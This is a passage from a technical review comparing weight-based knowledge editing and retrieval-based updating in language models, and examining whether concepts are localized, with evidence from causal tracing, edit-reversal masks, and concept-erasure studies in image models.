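Instead of constraining weight edits, one can leave the weights alone and give the model the new fact as text whenever a question needs it. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, argue that this is the better tool for small factual updates. Nobody has to find where the model stores a fact, so it doesn't matter whether concept locality holds. Because no weights change, overlap between concepts inside the model cannot spread the update.

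They also argue that someone who records that a country has a new president is unlikely to list everything that follows from it. A weight edit has to include those consequences or rely on the model to work them out from its altered weights. If the fact is in the prompt, the model can reason from it as it would from any other text.

Their method, *selective contextual reasoning* (SCR), keeps updates as sentences in a searchable store and handles each question in three steps.

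1. A retriever, which is a separate model that compares texts by meaning, finds the stored sentences most similar to the question.
2. The language model reads these sentences and either picks the one that bears on the question or reports that none does.
3. If it picked a sentence, it answers with that sentence in the prompt. Otherwise it answers the question alone, as it would have without any updates.

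### Why a small edit might do large damage

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why weight edits go wrong. The theory concerns how unevenly a layer uses its directions, rather than how many features share the layer, as superposition does.

They run a model on $n$ = 100,000 web texts and record one layer's output vector for each. They then divide the space into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma$, and the typical size of the signal along it is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the vector by $c$ along that direction, the relative change is

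$$R = \frac{|c|}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c|}{\sigma}$$

At $R = 1$, the shift is as large as the direction's typical signal. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 316 and another has 0.0316. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 316, gives typical signals of 1 and 0.0001. A shift of 0.01 then gives an $R$ of 0.01 in the first direction and 100 in the second.

Ren and colleagues use the term *dimensional collapse* for a layer in which some directions carry very weak signals. They measured it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layers output vectors with 4,096 dimensions. The effective rank in this table estimates how many of those dimensions a layer uses.

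| Layer | Effective rank | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,249 (79%) | 194 | 0.0000034 |
| 15 | 3,177 (78%) | 505 | 0.00012 |
| 30 | 2,066 (50%) | 4,922 | 0.000039 |
| 31 | 1,023 (25%) | 13,003 | 0.0031 |

In layer 30, the typical signal is about 16 in the strongest direction and about 0.0000001 in the weakest. In the worst case, where every edit pushes a weak direction the same way, $R$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

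Ren and colleagues stress that their claim is about relative fragility, "not semantic importance". A direction that carries almost no signal may also carry almost no information. Later layers respond to the absolute size of a change too, and a shift of 0.01 is small in absolute terms even when it is large relative to the direction's normal signal. A large $R$ therefore shows that the vector has become unusual, but not that the model's answer will change.

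### Problems with the measurements

After a single edit to Llama-3.1 with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, $R$ exceeded 1 in at least 4,093 of the 4,096 directions in every layer that Ren and colleagues list. Its average in layer 5 was 339, but nearly all of that comes from one direction, where $R$ was about 1.4 million. The average over the other directions was between 1 and 4. The extreme value may not mean much, because a singular value tens of millions of times smaller than the largest could be rounding error in single-precision arithmetic, a common default for such calculations that keeps about seven digits.

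Some of the measured change probably didn't come from the edits. In layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the average size of the change was the same to two decimal places for all three methods, although they use different formulas and do not all edit the same number of layers. Ren and colleagues also compared the 2,000 strongest directions in layer 30 before and after AlphaEdit edits, on a scale where 1 means no change. The score was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four. Accumulating damage should not disappear and return, so the recordings before and after an edit may have differed in some other way.

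The link between $R$ and the model's behaviour is also uncertain. As edits accumulated, reliability fell while $R$ rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Both quantities change with the number of edits, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. MEND is a counterexample, because one edit raised $R$ above 1 in at most 14 directions, yet after ten edits the model answered nothing correctly.

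Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion by analysing weight matrices instead of output vectors. Disturbing the strongest directions of feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 sharply reduced the model's scores on language tests, while disturbing the weakest by the same amount had little effect. Their method, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that involves the strong directions. With REVIVE added, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83% after 10,000 zsRE edits.

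The two accounts describe different objects, so both could be partly right. But Ren and colleagues expect the greatest relative distortion where signals are weak. REVIVE pushes edits into directions that probably produce weak signals, yet the edited models kept working. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

### Weight edits compared with retrieval

Ren and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly, so the case for retrieval doesn't depend on this theory. On six models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, they tested nine methods that change or add weights, along with SCR and GRACE, which stores edits in an external memory of internal vectors. Many earlier tests give the model the correct preceding words of the answer when checking each new word, which makes edits look more successful. Ren and colleagues instead let each model write its own answer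 and had a larger model judge it.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1 after about 1,300 zsRE edits, made one after another.

| Method | Exact question | Rewording | Other facts about the subject | Consequences of the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
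| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The last two columns measure specificity and portability. Specificity here is the share of correct answers, so the baseline is the unedited model's 14.3%, not 100%. AlphaEdit reduced the share of correct answers about the edited subjects by about two fifths, while SCR did not reduce it. The largest gap is in portability, where SCR scored more than five times as high as AlphaEdit.

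The methods failed after different numbers of edits. ROME's reliability fell from 80% after one edit to 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT still scored 71% after 500 edits but 0% after 1,000. AlphaEdit declined slowly on Llama-3.1 but failed completely in long runs on Llama-2-7B and Mistral with every setting that Ren and colleagues tried. They did not test UltraEdit or StableEdit, which have lasted through much longer runs, so their results don't show that all weight-editing methods fail.

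The tests also included updates about events, such as the founding of a company, which combine several facts. On Llama-3.1, SCR scored 53% on portability and AlphaEdit 14%. Specificity fell from 57% to 51% with SCR and to 20% with AlphaEdit. The comparison somewhat favours SCR, because SCR received the full description of each event, while the weight editors received separate facts that GPT-4o had extracted.

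The earlier study by He and colleagues compared SCR with ten methods on three models. They measured specificity as the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. These are their results for Llama-3.1 after 839 false statements about well-known people and things.

| Method | Exact question | Rewording | Specificity | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
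| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

On zsRE, AlphaEdit nearly matched SCR on exact questions (77% against 79%) and rewordings (65% against 67%), but was well behind on the other two measures. SCR also depends on how well the model uses the text in its prompt. With Llama-2, SCR answered only 52% of the exact questions about the 839 statements.

The two studies share three authors, who also developed SCR, so they are not independent evidence. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate check, using 506,035 questions built from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Retrieval could outperform editing methods on these questions, but so could continual fine-tuning combined with model merging, which blends the weights of several versions of a model. Because that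 approach still stores the new facts in the weights, the results count against current editing methods more than against storing new knowledge in weights in general.

### Edits in models that reason

Ren and colleagues also edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 53.5% before editing. After 100 edits, it was 53.1% with AlphaEdit and 0% with ROME. They state in their abstract that weight editing consistently damages core abilities, but AlphaEdit barely changed the mathematics score.

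The model often failed to give the edited answer after reasoning. One edit was supposed to make Dagobert the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The edited model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", then described Eteocles as a Frankish prince, and its final answer was "Clovis I". On zsRE, AlphaEdit's reliability with this model was 46%, compared with 90% for SCR.

### What retrieval costs and what it cannot remove

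Retrieval adds time to every query. In Ren and colleagues' test with 100 stored facts, SCR took 1.67 seconds per question and a model edited with AlphaEdit took 0.83. AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds to make each edit, while adding a sentence to SCR's store took almost no time. At those speeds, AlphaEdit uses less time overall once the model answers more than about 17 questions per edit.

A retriever is also more likely to find the wrong passage as the store grows. SCR's reliability on Llama-3.1 fell from 95% with 100 stored facts to 85% with 1,000. A real store also accumulates old versions of facts. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which retrieval systems struggled with outdated information, and notes that most such systems assume a largely unchanging collection of documents.

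Combining the two approaches did not solve these problems. With 1,000 facts, adding SCR to a model edited with AlphaEdit gave about the same reliability as SCR alone but reduced portability from 46% to 30%. Adding it to a model that MEMIT had already ruined gave a score of zero, because the model could no longer use what the retriever found.

A more basic limitation is that retrieval leaves the old knowledge in the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can send every question through the retriever, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. This does little harm when the update corrects an outdated fact, because the person who bypasses it merely gets the old answer, but it defeats the purpose of concept erasure. An external store can't remove nudity or an artist's style from a copy of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded, and neither can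 filters or other erasure methods that act only while the model runs. The case for retrieval is therefore strong for updating facts in language models, but it doesn't extend to removing concepts from image models whose weights are public.

### Deciding what an update applies to

Retrieval doesn't require knowing where a model stores a concept, but the system still has to determine which questions an update affects. The update is incomplete if the system misses a relevant question, and the result resembles leakage if it applies the update to an unrelated one.

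One false statement in He and colleagues' test is that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. After this update, a question about his country's currency should get the answer "Syrian pound", while a question about his mother's name should get the same answer as before. Both questions mention DiCaprio, so both resemble the stored sentence. He and colleagues found that questions about an edited subject's other facts were often so similar to the stored updates that similarity alone could not separate them from questions the update should affect. SCR therefore uses the language model to confirm that a sentence is relevant.

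GRACE applies a stored edit only when the model's internal vector is within a set distance of a stored one. This protected other facts well, but rewordings of the edited question usually fell outside that distance, and increasing it from 1 to 15 barely helped.

SCR's confirmation step also makes mistakes. For Llama-2 and the false statements about well-known subjects, Ren and colleagues report that specificity fell from 29.7% to 11.6%. In a stricter test, they counted the answers to out-of-scope questions that exactly matched the unedited model's. After a full series of updates, 46% matched for SCR, 1% for AlphaEdit and 100% for GRACE. SCR is supposed to answer from the question alone when no stored sentence is relevant, so many of the changed answers probably came from the model wrongly accepting a stored sentence.

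Retrieving more sentences also involves a trade-off. On Llama-2, retrieving five sentences instead of one gave He and colleagues their best overall result for the DiCaprio type of update, but it greatly reduced specificity.

Retrieval still has the problem of scope, but the problem is easier to handle there. In a weight edit, the overlap between keys determines which outputs change, and this overlap can reflect a shared word as easily as a shared meaning. SCR's language model has both the question and the update as input when it determines whether the update applies. Its mistakes are also easier to find and undo, because someone can see which sentence the model used and delete it without affecting anything else. However, questions about an update's consequences remain difficult. If an update moves the Louvre to Rome, the answer to "What language is spoken outside the museum that houses the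 Mona Lisa?" should change, but the retriever has to find the update from a question that doesn't contain the word "Louvre".

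## Is a concept stored in one place?

Where a model stores a fact affects weight editing but not retrieval. An edit changes only a few layers, and it is complete only if the rest of the network can no longer produce the old answer.

The four views lead to different expectations about editing. If Meng and colleagues are right that the middle feed-forward layers hold a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact, and little of the old fact should remain afterwards. Superposition is compatible with any location, because a concept could occupy a single layer and still share that layer with others. Wei and colleagues, who train on paraphrases and descriptions, expect an edit at one site to miss other routes to the fact. The case for retrieval is stronger if small edits leave the old knowledge in the weights.

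### Edits away from the traced layers

Meng and colleagues compared the traces with ROME's success only as averages over many facts. In 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, the researchers restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

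In the traces, many facts appeared outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit. ROME's average score was still 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

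When nearly every edit scores above 96%, a trace has little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest. But the result also held where scores varied more. The researchers tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and added four tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already had. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. The trace helped most in a task designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

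The researchers suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Suppose three layers each add 2 points to the score for "Paris", and an edit to a fourth layer adds 10 points to "Rome". "Rome" would then win 10 to 6, even though the fourth layer had stored nothing about the fact. The three old contributions would still be there, so a question that did not activate the edited key would still get "Paris". A difficulty with this explanation is that swapping the layers of a trained network badly damages it, so where information enters should matter more than it did in these experiments.

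Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Editable*, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar test. They ran MEMIT on five adjacent layers at a time and varied the starting layer. The choice of layers barely affected the success rate on CounterFact, or the quality of the answers in a second test of learning long free-form texts. They concluded that knowledge is distributed throughout the network rather than confined to particular layers. This doesn't follow, because, as in the "Rome" example, the edit could outweigh "Paris" from any layer, whether "Paris" came from three layers or from one.

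The choice of token did matter. When Deng and colleagues edited at the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject's name, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on rewordings. MEMIT's fell by similar amounts. These results support Meng and colleagues' account of which token matters. Deng and colleagues' own editor, UnKE, also changes only one place, training a single block of the network, including its attention layer. They found that it worked best at layer 7.

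If a fact is stored in one place, a reliable locating method should select the same parameters however the fact is worded. *KLoB* tests this with 13,675 facts, each in three wordings. It also requires those parameters to overlap with the ones selected for a two-step question that depends on the fact. The paper reports no results for existing methods, but Benz and colleagues tried a few rewordings on GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing linked the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence, and the fact of where the Space Needle is to layer 18 or 14. These layers all lie in the same broad region of a 48-layer network, so the examples are stronger evidence against storage in a single layer than against storage in a single region.

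### What an edit does inside a language model

In July 2026, Benz and colleagues also followed an edit through GPT-2 XL. At each layer, they converted the running vector into scores for the next token, which gives a rough view of the answer as it forms. They used the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa came at layer 39, when "Cape", probably the start of "Cape Town", entered the top ten. Three layers later, "South" ranked first. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" already ranked first by layer 24. They argue that if the edit had updated what the model knew about Musk, the new answer would have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

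This example covers one fact in one model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer inserted by an edit at layer 5 did not rank first until layer 23, though Benz and colleagues give no unedited comparison for that case. ROME also searches for a value that makes the new answer very likely, which could make that answer appear early regardless of where the old fact was stored. The example shows that the model processed an inserted fact differently from a learned one, but not where the learned one was stored.

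*One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026) describes a search for a set of positions in the edited matrix that would undo an edit if set to zero. The researchers trained one such mask on 3,000 CounterFact edits to make the original answer more likely than the inserted one, while removing few weights and otherwise preserving the model's behaviour. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits outside the training set.

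| Method and model | Share of the matrix removed | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases. One mask could therefore undo most edits, whatever fact they changed. For MEMIT, the mask had to cover only one of the edited layers.

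The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, both through the same route. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size, and later attention layers picked up this signal so strongly that it dominated the output. The mask removed both effects. When the mask was in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so more than a third of the edits still succeeded without the route the researchers call necessary.

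The evidence for a shared route is strong, at least in GPT-2 XL. In Llama-3.2, the average measured probability of the inserted answer was only about 0.0002, so that signal is hard to call dominant. The unseen edits also came from the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits. Every ROME edit uses the same formula and covariance matrix, which could give the edits a common weak point.

The mask is weaker evidence about where the original facts are stored. ROME adds a term to the old weight matrix, so anything that cancels this term could bring the old answer back, even if the fact had been stored in that matrix. The reversals do show that an edit can succeed without destroying the old fact. This helps explain why edits often fail to carry over to related questions, and perhaps why other researchers have detected edited facts from a model's internal vectors. The researchers did not test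 AlphaEdit or fine-tuning, which may work differently.

### Where image models hold a concept

In image models, whether a concept is stored in one place depends on the part of the model and on the model's design. Basu, Zhao and colleagues adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They added noise to the words for an object, style, colour or action, restored one layer's clean activations at every denoising step, and used CLIP to check whether the picture matched the prompt again.

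In the UNet, the network that removes noise from the image, many layers could restore the picture, and which layers did so varied with the attribute. The first self-attention layer, which passes information between regions of the image, restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject restored the picture, and this was true for all four attributes.

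Basu and colleagues designed an editing method, Diff-QuickFix, to target this site. It changes one matrix in the text encoder's first self-attention layer, using a formula much like TIME's, and takes less than a second. Editing this layer removed styles and objects, but the same edit in any of the other eleven self-attention layers barely changed the model's output. Here, unlike in GPT-J, the trace predicted where an edit would work.

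This may be because the UNet receives the prompt only through the text encoder. Changing how the encoder represents "Van Gogh" can therefore disconnect the name from the style without removing the style from the UNet. The traces were less useful for deciding where to edit the UNet. Most cross-attention layers had little effect on whether the picture recovered, yet TIME and UCE edit those layers successfully.

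Whether there is a single site also depends on the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found one in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SDXL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. They therefore tried a different test, LocoGen, which gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute and all the other layers the full prompt. If the attribute disappears from the picture, those layers control it.

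In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two adjacent layers controlled style and another two controlled objects. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough for style. Five human raters confirmed the expected change in about 93% of their judgments. Edits to these layers worked in several models, but not in DeepFloyd, where the controlling layers differed even between similar prompts. They started at layer 6 for the British monarch and at layer 12 for the US president. DeepFloyd's encoder also puts information about a subject into the tokens after its name, so an edit to the last token of the name misses that information.

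LocoGen finds the layers where the prompt's wording takes effect, but other layers could still hold part of what the model needs to draw a style.

Many newer image models use a transformer in place of a UNet. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of them, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They measured how much the words for a concept contributed to the image in each block, then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt to see whether the concept vanished. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and famous places depended on fewer blocks than animals did.

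Concepts of the same kind also differed in how many blocks had to be changed to remove them. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, replacing the prompt in four was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. An editor that always changes the same few layers might therefore remove one artist's style completely and another's only in part.

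Zarei and colleagues then fine-tuned only five blocks of PixArt-α to remove the styles of 30 artists. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less damage to related concepts. But changing any five blocks alters the model less than changing all 28, so the comparison does not show that these were the right five. They also tried every run of six adjacent blocks and found one that weakened styles slightly more than the six blocks their method had chosen.

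The part of a model where an edit works can also be used for many other concepts. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tested this in the first block of Stable Diffusion's text encoder by comparing Diff-QuickFix with a variant that pushes the block's output for nudity towards random vectors.

| Edit | Images with nudity, on prompts for unsafe content | Match between ordinary captions and their images |
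|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 0.310 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 7.1% | 0.273 |
| Push towards random vectors | 0.8% | 0.187 |

The stronger edit almost eliminated nudity, but it also made ordinary pictures match their captions much less well. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the first block holding basic features that many concepts share, which only later blocks combine into complete meanings. Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the weights of the first block, but it does so to redirect the target's representation in the output of the last block. They report a good balance between erasure and preservation for styles, objects and nudity, and the edited encoder also worked in FLUX without further training.

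HiRM's success suggests that the best place to change the weights need not be where the complete concept forms. The failure of the cruder edit also shows that finding a single effective site, as concept locality suggests we might, does not guarantee concept isolation.

### What would settle the question

Defenders of ROME and similar methods can reply that an editor only needs a place where a change works, whether or not the model stores the concept there. This reply is reasonable for updating a fact, because overriding the old answer may be enough if people mostly ask direct questions. It is less convincing for erasure, where someone may deliberately look for another way to recover the old concept, or for facts with many consequences.

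The reply also weakens an argument by Meng and colleagues. They took ROME's success in the middle layers as support for their account of where facts are stored, but an edit there could succeed by overriding contributions from elsewhere. Deng and colleagues' opposite inference fails for the same reason, so a successful edit is poor evidence about where facts are stored.

The strict form of concept locality, in which one site holds everything about a concept, has little support in either language models or image models. A weaker form is more plausible, since language models seem to rely heavily on the last token of a subject's name when they recall a fact, and a few layers control certain styles in some image models. How far this holds depends on the model and the concept.

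A better test would delete a fact instead of inserting a new one. Researchers could replace the traced layers' output for the subject with a neutral value, so that no new answer competes with the old one. They would then ask for the fact directly, in reverse and through its consequences, and repeat the test with the same number of layers elsewhere. If the fact disappeared from every kind of question only when they replaced the traced layers' output, that would be strong evidence for concept locality. If the old answer survived, the model must be able to produce it from somewhere else. The results would need careful interpretation, because *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites earlier work in which later layers partly compensated for a disabled layer. But if the rest of the network can restore a fact, that fact is not stored in one place in the sense that a complete edit requires.

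Researchers could also train a new fact into one layer while keeping all other weights fixed, so that they know where the fact is stored. If causal tracing pointed to a different layer, it would be an unreliable guide to storage. If tracing found the right layer but ROME could change the fact just as well by editing a layer ten layers away, that would confirm that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it.

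## Does overlap predict which outputs an edit will change?

Edits often succeed in layers that causal tracing does not identify, so tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Overlap could still predict what an edit will damage. If outputs change more where measured overlap is greater, an editor could check a target's overlap before editing, then protect the concepts at risk or choose not to edit the target. Such a relationship would also support the view that leakage comes from how models store concepts. If damage instead depends mainly on the editing method, that would strengthen the case for better constraints.

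Overlap can also predict damage without causing it. Concepts that overlap inside a model usually resemble each other in name, meaning or appearance too, and any of these similarities could help an edit spread.

### Thirteen ways to erase a concept

According to a theorem by Wang and colleagues, completely erasing a concept must disturb overlapping concepts. In September 2026, they tested this prediction on Stable Diffusion v1.4 by erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, one at a time, with thirteen methods. Nine of the methods alter the model, and four intervene only while it generates an image. Before any erasure, the researchers estimated each target's entanglement coefficient κ, using 50 prompts for the target and 50 for each of thirteen other concepts, ten plausibly related and three unrelated. The related concepts whose average activation was close to the target's became its neighbours.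 A target activation counted as shared if its distance from some neighbour's activation was no greater than the typical distance between two of the target's own activations.

After each erasure, a CLIP classifier chose one of 65 labels for every new image. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on prompts for neighbours divided by its accuracy with the unedited model. The table gives averages over the five targets for six of the methods.

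| Method | Target removed | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT (acts during generation) | 82.6% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| SLD (acts during generation) | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

On average, none of the thirteen methods both removed more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours. SEOT did little damage to neighbours, but the erased concept still appeared in about a quarter of the images from prompts that hinted at it without naming it. Nearly every method preserved controls much better than neighbours, as expected if damage spreads through overlap.

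Comparing the targets tests κ more directly. These are the shares of neighbours that four methods preserved. ESD is an early fine-tuning method, and AdvUnlearn, like STEREO, trains the model to resist prompts that might bring the concept back.

| Target | κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD | SEOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32% | 83% | 83% | 98% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 28% | 72% | 87% | 82% |
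| Horse | 0.81 | 15% | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 14% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 2% | 63% | 94% | 84% |

With STEREO and AdvUnlearn, preservation falls at every step as κ rises. But with ESD, preservation is highest when the target is dogs, the most entangled target.

Uneven erasure may explain the difference. ESD removed 94.5% of bears but only 75% of dogs and 66% of cats. For ESD, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse order) between neighbour preservation and κ is 0.1, while the correlation between neighbour preservation and how thoroughly ESD removed the target is −0.8. The theorem concerns targets erased equally well, which ESD's were not. So κ may be informative only when erasure is nearly complete.

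The choice of method also mattered more than κ. For castles, preservation ranged from 32% to 98% across the four methods, although SEOT and STEREO both removed nearly every castle.

### Neighbours that belong to the target

The neighbours for dogs were puppies, Labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs. A model that had completely lost the concept of a dog should not be able to draw any of them, so STEREO's 2% could count as a success. As with the lynx, whether a change is leakage depends on what the edit was meant to cover.

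The other targets differ in how many of their neighbours are really examples of the target. Four of the five neighbours for bears are bears (the exception is the koala), and four of the seven for horses are ponies, mares, stallions and foals. Only one of the five neighbours for cats, the kitten, is a cat in the everyday sense. The neighbours for castles are fortresses, palaces, citadels, keeps, manors and cathedrals, which are mostly other kinds of building. Ranking the targets this way gives the same order as ranking them by κ, so the effects of overlap and scope cannot be separated using these five targets.

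Wang and colleagues later added five targets (snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars), with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, and erased them with four methods. Nearly all the neighbours of these targets are examples of the target, such as cobras for snakes and sedans for cars, so scope varies much less. Preservation still fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65% to 59% on average. With STEREO, it fell from 25% for snakes to 16% for cars, though not at every step.

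This smaller effect may be an underestimate, because two of the methods erased the more entangled targets less thoroughly. ESD removed 98% of snakes but only 40% of trees and 61% of cars. But the classifier had trouble with some of these concepts even before the edits. In the snake test, it recognized the intended concept in only 31% of the unedited model's pictures of neighbours and controls. The added targets suggest that overlap has an effect beyond that of scope, though a much smaller one than the contrast between castles and dogs implies.

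In the results for individual targets, only SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castles and ESD on snakes passed both the 90% removal and 80% preservation thresholds. Castles and snakes are the two targets with the lowest κ, which is why Wang and colleagues propose checking κ before erasure. The pattern is promising, but ten targets are too few to set a cut-off.

### Movement inside the model and damage in the picture

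The theorem limits how far activations must move, so Wang and colleagues also measured that movement. The activations of neighbours moved by an average of 76 units after STEREO erased castles and 257 after it erased dogs. Dividing κ by the movement, with a small correction for incomplete erasure, gave almost the same number for all five targets. STEREO's spread was less than 8%, compared with 24% to 57% for the other four methods they tested.

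STEREO took κ and movement from different layers, which weakens its apparently precise confirmation of the theorem. At the layer where STEREO measured movement, κ is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, which reverses their order. With κ from that layer, the ratio varies more than threefold across the targets, and the rank correlation between κ and movement drops from 0.9 to 0.6.

How far an edit moved a concept's neighbours was also a poor guide to whether they were preserved in the images. ESD moved the neighbours of castles by 128 units and preserved 83% of them, while STEREO moved them by only 76 units and preserved 32%. ESD moved the neighbours of dogs farther than those of any other target, yet preserved 94%. Some directions evidently affect the finished image much more than others, and neither κ nor the total distance distinguishes between them.

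The estimates do not carry over from one model to another. In SDXL, κ for castles was 0.72 instead of 0.27. ESD preserved 91% of the neighbours for cats, 85% for castles and 77% for dogs in SDXL, which matches the order of κ, but the comparison has only three targets. FLUX has no equivalent cross-attention layer, so the researchers tried a substitute measure, which was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots. ESD nevertheless preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbours in FLUX, compared with 95% to 99% of controls. An editor could not have used κ to anticipate this damage.

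All ten targets were kinds of object. Artists' styles, real people and harmful content, which are the usual reasons for erasing anything, remain untested.

### Comparing facts before an edit

For language models, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a measure that compares two facts directly. To compute CLaRE, they run the model on a prompt for each fact and record the running vector at the last token of the subject's name. They take it from the deepest of the layers that causal tracing associates with facts, which is layer 9 in Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-J and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

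$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

It is rougher than the interference coefficient $p$, which uses the keys of the edited matrix and corrects for the directions that most keys share. An earlier measure, GradSim, compares gradients instead. A fact's gradient describes how every weight in the model would have to change to make that fact more likely, and two facts score highly if these changes are similar.

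Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts from three existing datasets and chose 1,000 pairs for each of the three models. They edited one fact in each pair with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related methods. For the other fact, they measured the change in the right answer's log probability and the distance between the model's scores for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods.

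| Model and measure of change | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, answer's probability | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL, all scores | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| GPT-J, answer's probability | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| GPT-J, all scores | 0.63 to 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Llama 3, answer's probability | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Llama 3, all scores | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

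These are high correlations for a measure that needs no edit, and CLaRE beat GradSim in every comparison. CLaRE also needs little enough storage to use on a whole collection of facts. For Llama 3, GradSim would need about 32 gigabytes per fact, or more than 360 terabytes for this collection. CLaRE's vectors for the same facts fit in about 190 megabytes.

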